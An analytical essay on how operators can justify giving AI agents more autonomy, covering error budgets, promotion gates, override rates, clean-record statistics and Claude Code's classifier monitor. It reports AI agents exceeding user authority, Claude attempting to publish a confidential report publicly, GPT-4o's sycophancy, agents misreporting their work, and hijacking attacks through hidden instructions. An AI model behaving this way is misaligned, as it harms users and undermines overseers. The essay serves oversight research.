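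AWS doesn't give a value for the floor, though it can determine whether an agent is promoted. When operators reject the agent's proposals, the rejection rate caps its safety score, so an agent with 30% of its proposals rejected can score at most 70 for safety. If it scores 70 for both safety and accuracy and its other scores are perfect, its average is 86.5. That is high enough for promotion from T2 to T3, where people no longer approve high-risk actions in advance, unless the floor is above 70.

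Promotion is gradual, but demotion is immediate. To be promoted, an agent must keep its score above a threshold for the entire window of 50 actions, and that threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier. An agent therefore needs 96 to enter T4 but stays there until its score falls to 91. Without that margin, an agent whose score hovered around 91 would gain and lose full access every few actions. The tier therefore depends on the agent's previous tier as well as its score, so an agent at 93 is in T3 if it is on its way up and in T4 if it is on its way down. The CASE rule doesn't take the previous tier into account, so its operator would have to add this.

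A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers. It checks each tool call against the policies for the agent's current tier and normally doesn't list the tools that the tier forbids. A demotion restores the policy that blocks higher-tier actions, so it works without the agent's cooperation. When one agent delegates work to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies to all of that work. AWS also sets no allowance for unauthorised tool calls in the adversarial tests before release, so a single one blocks a new version of an agent from going live.

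None of the five dimensions measures the money at stake. If accuracy is the share of correct actions, one mistake in 50 lowers it by two points and the overall score by half a point, whether the mistake cost $30 or $500,000. The refund agent makes about 670 decisions a day, so at one action per decision the mistake would drop out of the 50-action window in under two hours. Fifty actions are also far too few to reveal a rare failure. An operator could reduce these problems with a longer window and a cap on refunds, since AWS makes the weights and thresholds configurable. AWS offers the design as a starting template and reports no results from its use.

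### The Agent SRE toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) announced seven open-source packages. One of them, Agent SRE, provides SLOs, error budgets and canary releases for agents.

Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), lists default objectives that include 99.5% of tasks completed successfully over 30 days, 99.9% of tool calls made to the right tool over seven days, and full compliance with policy over 24 hours. When an agent exhausts its budget, the toolkit can send an alert, freeze new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. By default, it only sends an alert.

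None of these responses does what is central to the CASE rule, which is to return decisions to a person while the agent keeps working. The toolkit has trust scores, from 0 to 1,000 in five tiers, and permission levels called execution rings, but these belong to other packages. An operator who wanted the error budget to control them would have to build the connection.

The toolkit is stricter about new versions of an agent. *Agent SRE*, Microsoft's overview of the package, describes a sample rollout in which a new version runs in shadow for an hour, then handles 5%, 25% and finally all of the traffic. The toolkit automatically rolls the version back if the burn rate exceeds 5, spending looks abnormal, or the agent violates a policy even once.

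The error budget records each event only as good or bad, so it also can't distinguish a large mistake from a small one. The toolkit has separate dollar limits, but its examples apply them to the cost of running the agent. In one example, an agent approves a $49.99 refund and the toolkit records a cost of 17 cents, two for looking up the order and 15 for the language model. A $500,000 refund might cost about the same to process, in which case a limit of $2 per task wouldn't stop it.

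Operators should also check the error budget's arithmetic before linking it to an agent's permissions. The specification gives the budget as a fraction, such as 0.005, but the example in Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Reliability Engineering* adds 1 to consumption for each failure. Five failures in 100 events therefore bring consumption to 5.0 against a total budget of 0.005. Under the specification's rule, the first failure would have exhausted the budget, but the tutorial's sample output shows it as not exhausted.

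The burn rate has a similar problem. Five failures in 100 against an objective of 99.5% should give a burn rate of 10. The specification's formula gives about 26 million, because it divides the allowed error rate, but not the observed rate, by the number of seconds in the period. An objective of 100%, the default for policy compliance, leaves a budget of zero, which the specification would class as exhausted before the agent had done anything.

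### Adding money and human attention

An error budget limits only failures. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a 2026 paper on agents that run networks and computing services, gives an agent budgets for tool calls, tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), time and risk. These budgets apply to a single investigation, so an agent that is making no progress has to stop, hand over or roll back.

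Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an "agentic autonomy budget" that covers money, risk and human attention together. Risk includes how much damage a failure could do, how far it could spread and whether anyone can reverse it. Human attention includes the time people spend on approving, clarifying and repairing the agent's work. Before a task begins, the operator chooses the plan p with the highest value of

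E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

V is the value of work that passes all required checks, C is the cost of running the agent, L is the loss from failures, and H is the human attention needed. E marks an expected value. The organisation sets the weights λ, μ and ν. Any plan must also satisfy the organisation's security rules, policies and SLOs.

The formula uses expected loss, so a possible large mistake affects the decision before it happens. Suppose the refund agent gets one refund in 200 wrong and each wrong refund loses the whole amount. An employee can check a refund for $1 and catches four mistakes in five. Checking a $30 refund saves 12 cents on average, which is less than the check costs, while checking a $5,000 refund saves $20. The average saving equals the cost of the check at $250, so the retailer should let the agent issue smaller refunds on its own and have an employee approve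 larger ones.

The CASE rule would treat both refunds alike until the budget began to run low. But the autonomy budget needs an estimate of how often the agent fails, and the retailer may not have one for the rarest and most expensive mistakes. Bhati presents the autonomy budget as a proposal for others to test.

A practical weakness of the CASE rule is that it relies on people being available to take decisions back from the agent when the budget runs low. If checking a refund takes two minutes, checking all 20,000 takes about 670 hours a month, or the work of four full-time employees. Yet *The CASE Framework* also advises companies to count manual oversight as toil, the reliability engineers' term for repetitive work, and to set targets for reducing it. A retailer that met those targets might have nobody to take the decisions back, and would then have to choose between slow refunds and letting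 the agent continue after it has used up its budget.

### Harm to people who never agreed to it

The mistakes that an error budget allows often harm people other than the operator. When the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer loses money, while the retailer keeps the refund and saves the cost of an employee. The customer on account 132 hadn't made a request at all. One can object that the retailer has no right to plan for 100 such mistakes a month and treat any smaller number as a success.

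Employees make mistakes too. If they get one refund in 100 wrong, the retailer already makes 200 mistakes a month. An agent that stays within its budget would halve that number, so rejecting it would leave more customers worse off. Nobody asked customers to agree to the employees' error rate either. The budget at least puts the rate in writing, so the retailer can check it and others can criticise it.

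This is a good argument for comparing the agent with the people it replaces, but the error budget isn't based on that comparison. The retailer chose the 99.5% objective. If its employees get only one refund in 500 wrong, they make 40 mistakes a month, and the budget allows the agent 60 more than that. To use this argument, the retailer would have to measure its employees' errors on the same kinds of case, using the same definition of an error.

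An agent that makes fewer mistakes than the employees may not keep that advantage under the CASE rule. Suppose it makes only 20 mistakes a month. Most of its error budget is unused, so the retailer widens its scope, and can keep doing so until the mistakes approach 100. The retailer gets the savings from each expansion, while customers bear at least some of the extra mistakes. Google's engineers also use spare error budget to release features faster, but the users who put up with the failures get the features too. A wrongly refused customer gets little from the agent's wider scope. The retailer could prevent this rise in mistakes by lowering the allowance as the agent improves.

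Even if the agent makes the same number of mistakes as employees did, different customers may be harmed. Employees' mistakes may be spread across all customers, while an agent may fail repeatedly on one kind of case. If all 100 of its mistakes affect a group of 500 customers with foreign bank accounts, one in five of them gets a wrong decision, although the overall error rate is 0.5%. Making fewer mistakes overall wouldn't justify that to those customers. The retailer would need to check error rates for separate groups of customers, with fewer cases for estimating each rate.

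The reply is weakest for serious harm. Most customers would probably accept a small risk of a wrong refund if the retailer corrected it promptly. But the retailer can't compensate someone in the same way if their home address reaches a violent former partner. If the retailer could have blocked the disclosure, a similar error rate among employees doesn't justify putting that person at risk.

An error budget also doesn't settle what the retailer owes a customer after a mistake. The retailer can answer part of the objection by correcting every error it finds, however much budget remains, and by letting customers ask for a human decision. But the option to ask doesn't help the customer on account 132, who has no reason to contact the retailer until a parcel goes missing.

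## Which signals could justify a promotion

The retailer can't count the mistake on account 132 against its error budget until somebody notices it. Any record an operator uses to promote an agent likewise contains only the failures someone detected. The argument for staged autonomy starts from the premise that the operator notices the failures that matter, which depends on what the operator measures.

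### Four requirements for a gate signal

A gate is a rule, written in advance, that specifies the evidence required for a promotion. A gate signal is a measurement used in that rule, such as the share of proposed refunds that employees reject. A good gate signal meets four requirements.

A signal that could justify a promotion gets worse when the agent harms more people. A count of error messages doesn't do this, because a harmful change may not produce an error. For example, the customer database reported the harmful change to account 132 as a success.

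A signal that could justify a promotion has to arrive soon enough to affect the decision. Promotions allow more time than demotions. If customers usually dispute an agent's wrong refusals within six weeks, a retailer can delay a promotion for six weeks, but it can't wait that long to learn that an agent it has already promoted is getting worse.

A signal that could justify a promotion doesn't depend on the agent's own report, because an agent that misunderstood a task may well report that it finished the task correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents, and 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents do what they claim to be doing.

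It also remains informative as autonomy grows, unlike the rejection rate. If employees no longer review refunds, they can't reject any, so the rejection rate falls to zero regardless of what the agent does.

In April 2025 OpenAI approved a release on a signal that didn't track harm. It tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small share of users, much like a canary release. Those users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released the update anyway. The new version endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

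The user comparison measured whether people liked the answers. Someone with a bad business plan may well prefer the model that praises it, so the comparison could favour a sycophantic model over an honest one. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The gate used much the same signal as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal where that signal was misleading. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such behaviour even when user comparisons look good.

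### Seven signals compared

An operator can choose from several other signals. A near miss is an action that could have done harm but didn't, because of luck or a later check. A seeded test is a case with a known right answer, placed in ordinary work. In an audit of outcomes, a person checks a random sample of finished decisions against independent records. The override rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that a human rejects or changes.

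| Signal | Tracks real harm? | Soon enough? | Independent of the agent's report? | Keeps its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Partly; it can miss side effects | Usually | Only if something else checks the result | Yes, on the same tasks |
| Override rate | Only harm that reviewers notice | Yes | Partly; reviewers may rely on the agent's description | No; it ends when approvals end |
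| Blocked actions | Only harm that the filter recognises | Yes | Yes, if the filter judges the action itself | Partly; new permissions bring unfamiliar actions |
| Near misses | Yes, if someone notices them | Usually | Yes, if logs or people reveal them | Partly; fewer people are watching |
| Complaints | Only harm that people notice and report | Often not | Yes | Mostly |
| Seeded tests | Only the failures that someone planted | Yes | Yes | Only with new cases for the new level |
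| Audited outcomes | Yes, within the sample | For promotions, usually | Yes, with independent records | Yes |

Several of these signals are more useful for stopping a promotion than for justifying one. Many complaints are good evidence of a problem, but having few is poor evidence that all is well, because customers who receive money they weren't owed have no reason to complain. Similarly, if an agent's blocked actions fall from 50 a week to 10, it may have become more careful, or it may be doing harmful things that the filter doesn't detect.

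Near misses are useful because they can reveal a cause before anyone suffers a loss. Anthropic describes one from its own offices, in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. The company learned that the agent might respond to a failed upload by choosing a much riskier destination. An operator would want to know that before removing approvals from any agent that handles confidential files.

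In a seeded test, the operator knows how many failures were planted and can calculate the share that went unnoticed. But seeded tests cover only failures that somebody thought of, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

Audited outcomes come closest to meeting all four requirements, if the auditor uses the right records. In the account 132 case, the support ticket contained the typo. An auditor who compared the agent's action with the ticket would have marked it correct, and would have found the mistake only by checking the customer's original request. Audits are also slow and expensive, and many teams don't do them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited the agents' actions.

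The retailer could base promotions on audits and use the faster signals to decide whether to postpone one. For example, if the audits look good but complaints double, it should find out why before giving the agent more autonomy.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Operators usually start with test results, and most tests report how often an agent succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* adds 12 measures, in four groups, of how the agent behaves across repeated runs, under changed conditions and when it fails.

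Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a given task, its score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on a given kind of case, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 80% of cases. One always gets domestic refunds right and foreign ones wrong, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds four times in five on every kind of case, so its consistency is 0.36. The retailer could promote the first agent for domestic refunds and withhold foreign ones. It couldn't do this with the second agent, which might fail on any case.

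Robustness is how much of an agent's success rate remains when conditions change. Researchers have tested it by making tools fail, changing the format of data and rewording instructions without changing their meaning.

Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and it has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use its confidence to choose which refunds to check.

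Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with the other measures could hide rare but severe harm. The safety formula can also hide such harm. An agent that commits a maximum-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a violation a quarter as severe in 4% of tasks.

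The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. Calibration and safety improved noticeably in newer models, but consistency improved little. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most models handled failing tools and reformatted data well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Overall reliability rose only slightly, even though accuracy rose a lot.

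The weak progress on discrimination matters for operators who want an agent to handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. This arrangement relies on the agent's own report of its confidence, although the operator can check past reports against results. If the agent is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, it will keep cases it should have passed on. The customer-service results are also relevant to the refund agent, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

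These results come from only two sets of tasks, and companies have since released newer models. The customer-service set was also small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answer keys. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy and improved their calibration, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

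Some companies already let automated tests alone decide whether an agent's change goes live. In an August survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, 32% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already allow this for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The combined share of 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. The August survey covered 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July survey covered a separate group, so the change may not reflect companies in general.

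Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. This suggests that passing internal tests is weak evidence that customers won't be harmed, and so a poor sole basis for removing human review. The figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as a company with one in two.

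### How Claude Code's approvals became automatic

Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented case of removing human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. A second language model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. It blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user authorised, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

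The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents those explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision. A version Anthropic tried that also included the agent's messages and tool outputs was worse at judging whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

At launch the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The true miss rate is uncertain because the second sample is so small. That sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so Anthropic couldn't test the classifier on overreach that nobody had noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic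 examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action by hand.

The number of blocked actions gives little idea of how many dangerous ones got through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the launch version of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it allowed 81% of the unauthorised actions, many of which the classifier never checked. Some blocks may also be mistakes. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions and no dangerous ones has a 10% chance of a block.

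Anthropic opened auto mode to all users in July and made it the default in August. In October, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow on most individual and team plans. *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode on other plans too, for terminal and code-editor sessions with newer versions of Claude Code. Users can still choose manual approval.

One reason for the August change was that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% at launch. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them. That seems likely, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks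 or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. An override rate doesn't include actions taken without a permission prompt.

### What the tester study and the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how well people review commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

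The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. If similar testers had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so adding a human reviewer helps little if that person approves commands without checking them carefully.

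The 13.6% may be too high or too low for developers doing their own work. The testers had no code of their own at risk and may have wanted to finish quickly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of those asked about permissions said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often ambiguous.

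The comparison with auto mode is stronger evidence because the testers and auto mode were given the same commands, but it measures only how many dangerous commands each missed. A reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode rejected in the study.

The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described reviewing them as exhausting. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, since Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomised when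 the dangerous command appeared.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review and whose users had agreed to such use of their data. A language model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

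These sessions involved real projects, so they avoid the main weakness of the tester study. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would then mean 63 sessions with serious harm with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. This could happen if the system flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous action, since these would raise the number of flagged sessions without adding any harm.

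Users also chose their own mode at the time, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages leave out any harmful sessions that the safety system failed to flag. The comparison is evidence against the idea that manual approval reliably prevents serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode halves the risk.

Outside firms tested auto mode too. The safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in real coding sessions and reported the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in outside content, and never succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster from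 such attacks, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. Planted attacks are good for finding weaknesses, but they are little help in estimating how often an agent makes a dangerous mistake when nobody is attacking it.

### What a low override rate is worth

An override rate mixes the agent's behaviour with the reviewers' behaviour. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and f the share of good proposals that they reject, then

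override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the refund agent gets one refund in 50 wrong, and employees review all 20,000 of its decisions in a month without rejecting any good ones. The agent makes 400 mistakes. If the employees catch four in five, they reject 320 decisions and the override rate is 1.6%. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, they reject 54 and the rate is about 0.3%. The retailer then lets through 346 mistakes instead of 80, even though the agent is no better. A gate that required an override rate below 1% would promote the agent in the second case only because the employees missed more of its mistakes.

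A single approval is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the Claude Code figures roughly suggest. About one in 1,120 approved commands would then be dangerous, so an approved command is only slightly safer than an unreviewed one. Salerno and colleagues also advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

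Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with files, and human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it showed a short command that would run a script but not what the script would do.

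The retailer can make the override rate more useful by measuring what share of mistakes its employees catch. It could place 500 wrong refunds in the month's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from being paid out. If employees reject 68 of them, their catch rate is 13.6%. Dividing the 54 rejections of real refunds by 0.136 gives an estimate of about 400 real mistakes. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones and the employees reject few good refunds. The estimate is imprecise when the catch rate is this low. An audit of approved refunds would help check it.

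The low override rate shows that the retailer is getting little from the employees' review, but it doesn't show that the agent is ready to work without one. Although dropping the review would add only 54 wrong refunds a month, which may cost the retailer less than the review does, the agent would then make 400 mistakes against an error budget of 100.

Anthropic argued for auto mode on the grounds that people were catching few dangerous commands and the classifier would catch more. This is a stronger case than treating the low override rate as evidence that Claude was safe. It supports switching to a better reviewer where the existing review is weak, but not removing review altogether. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

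## How much a clean record proves

A clean record is a run of actions in which no serious failure was observed. The second premise of the argument for staged autonomy requires a record long enough to bound the agent's failure rate. Suppose the retailer audits every decision its refund agent makes, using records good enough to catch the mistake on account 132, and finds no serious mistake in the first 50. AWS's design promotes an agent based on a window of that length, but 50 clean actions rule out only a serious failure rate above about one in 17. Few operators could wait for a record long enough to show that failures are as rare as one in 100,000.

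### The rule of three

If an agent fails each action independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 50 actions without a failure about 60% of the time, so a clean run of 50 barely distinguishes it from a perfect agent.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, one looks for the p at which so long a run of luck would occur only 5% of the time:

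(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in n actions, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty clean actions are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, and 250 with a rate as high as 1.2%. At 5.8%, the refund agent would make about 1,160 mistakes a month against an error budget of 100.

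The 95% means that an agent worse than the limit would produce such a clean run less than one time in 20. The chance that this particular agent is better than the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

A single failure in n actions raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, p, by more than half, from about 3/n to about 4.74/n. The chance of at most one failure is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% at the higher limit.

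| Failure rate to rule out | Actions needed with no failure | Actions needed with one failure | Time for a clean record at 20,000 decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | Half a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | Four or five days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | About 474,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.74 million | 12½ years |

The retailer can rule out common mistakes quickly, so it has no good reason to promote an agent after only 50 actions. It would need more than 12 years of clean decisions to rule out a $500,000 mistake that occurs once in a million decisions, but a cap on refunds removes that risk immediately.

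The test can also reject good agents. Suppose a gate requires 2,995 decisions without a failure, to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. An agent needs a true failure rate of about one in 13,400 to have an 80% chance of passing. If the gate instead allows one failure in 4,740 decisions, a rate of about one in 5,750 gives the same chance. The retailer waits longer with the second gate but turns away fewer good agents. It has to choose between the two gates beforehand, because restarting the count after every failure would let almost any agent through eventually.

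The same reasoning applies to records that contain failures. Anthropic's classifier missed nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%), which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 8% to 30%. A safeguard is harder to measure when the failures it guards against are rarer, because there are fewer cases to test it on. Anthropic explains that its sample is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it.

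### Failures that nobody noticed

So far the operator has seen every failure. If reviewers notice only a share d of them, the rate of noticed failures is d × p, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

The testers Anthropic hired stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the retailer's employees caught serious mistakes at the same rate, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 22/n instead of 3/n. The retailer would then need 22,000 clean decisions, not 3,000, to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A month of 20,000 decisions in which employees noticed nothing serious could still include 22 serious mistakes. If their catch rate fell to 5%, as the testers' did after 50 or more prompts, the limit would be 60/n.

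The catch rate is an estimate too. If employees reject 68 of 500 planted refunds, their true rate could be from about 11% to 17%. A cautious retailer would therefore use 11%, which gives 27/n.

Dividing by an average catch rate also assumes that reviewers are about equally good at spotting every kind of serious failure. Employees might catch most refunds on ineligible orders but no mistakes like the one on account 132, where the ticket they check against contains the typo. For those mistakes d is zero, so the formula gives no limit, however many tickets employees approve. The retailer would need a separate catch rate for each kind of mistake, and should treat any kind it has never planted or audited as unmeasured.

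### When failures come in groups

The rule of three assumes that each action is an independent test. Suppose the refund agent gets one decision in 1,000 wrong on average, or 20 a month. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a clean month is about two in a billion. Suppose instead that the agent makes mistakes only when a bank changes the format of its payment files, which happens about once in ten months and causes 200 wrong refunds in a night. The average is still 20 a month, but about nine months in ten are clean.

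After three clean months, the retailer would have 60,000 clean decisions. The rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 20,000, but the true rate is 20 times higher. Format changes cause the failures, and the retailer may not have sampled any, even among so many refunds.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. If n actions fall into groups of m, and the results of any two actions in a group have a correlation of ρ, then

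effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0, every action counts in full. With ρ = 1, each group counts as one action, however large it is.

The 720 failed attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, so the upper limit on the success rate depends on how correlated the runs of each scenario are. If all 720 runs were independent, the limit is 0.4%. If every run of a scenario would turn out the same way, the sample is effectively 72 and the limit is about 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 131 and the limit is 2.3%. The results can't settle which correlation is right, because every attempt failed, which is consistent with all three.

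Successful attacks show signs of grouping, though. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic reports that those attacks succeeded more often in tasks that used a browser. The clean result is also weak evidence that auto mode works. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time, even without auto mode.

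Agents are especially prone to grouped failures because copies of an agent share a model, a prompt and a set of tools. A company that runs 1,000 copies for one day records many actions but tests them only under that day's conditions. If an agent always handles a given kind of refund the same way, a second success on that kind adds almost nothing to the first. The retailer would learn more from 3,000 varied cases, spread over several months and including some unusual days, than from 30,000 similar ones.

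### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The usual target for an airliner's flight controls is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running on 1,000 computers.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical test could establish such low failure rates, even for software with built-in redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that verifying this independence at such low rates would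 require the same impossible amount of testing.

The same objection applies when an operator adds a second safeguard to an agent, as Anthropic's tester study shows. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall. Commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people to spot too. An operator who used the testers' overall catch rate to estimate their value as a backup would have arrived at a figure more than twice the real one.

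Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by another route, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record implies for someone who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate. If a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

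An agent with a clean record has about an even chance of completing the same number of actions again without a failure. After 50 clean actions, for example, it has only about a 50% chance of completing the next 50 cleanly. The operator would need to see about 950 clean actions to be 95% confident about the next 50.

The argument reached a wider audience through driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars matched that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12½ years to cover that distance.

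That is the easiest case. If the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone and need other kinds of evidence. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of the 1993 papers.

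*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raised the more technical objection that RAND's model and two from the car industry used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For one failure, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2.6/n, when the correct figure is 4.74/n. For no failures, it gives a limit of zero. The objection hardly applies to the 11-billion-mile figure, which involves about 100 deaths, and doesn't apply to the 275 million, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula. But an operator with only one or two failures should not use the normal distribution.

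### What Waymo's mileage establishes

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless cars had covered 1.3 million miles. The project later became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
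|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
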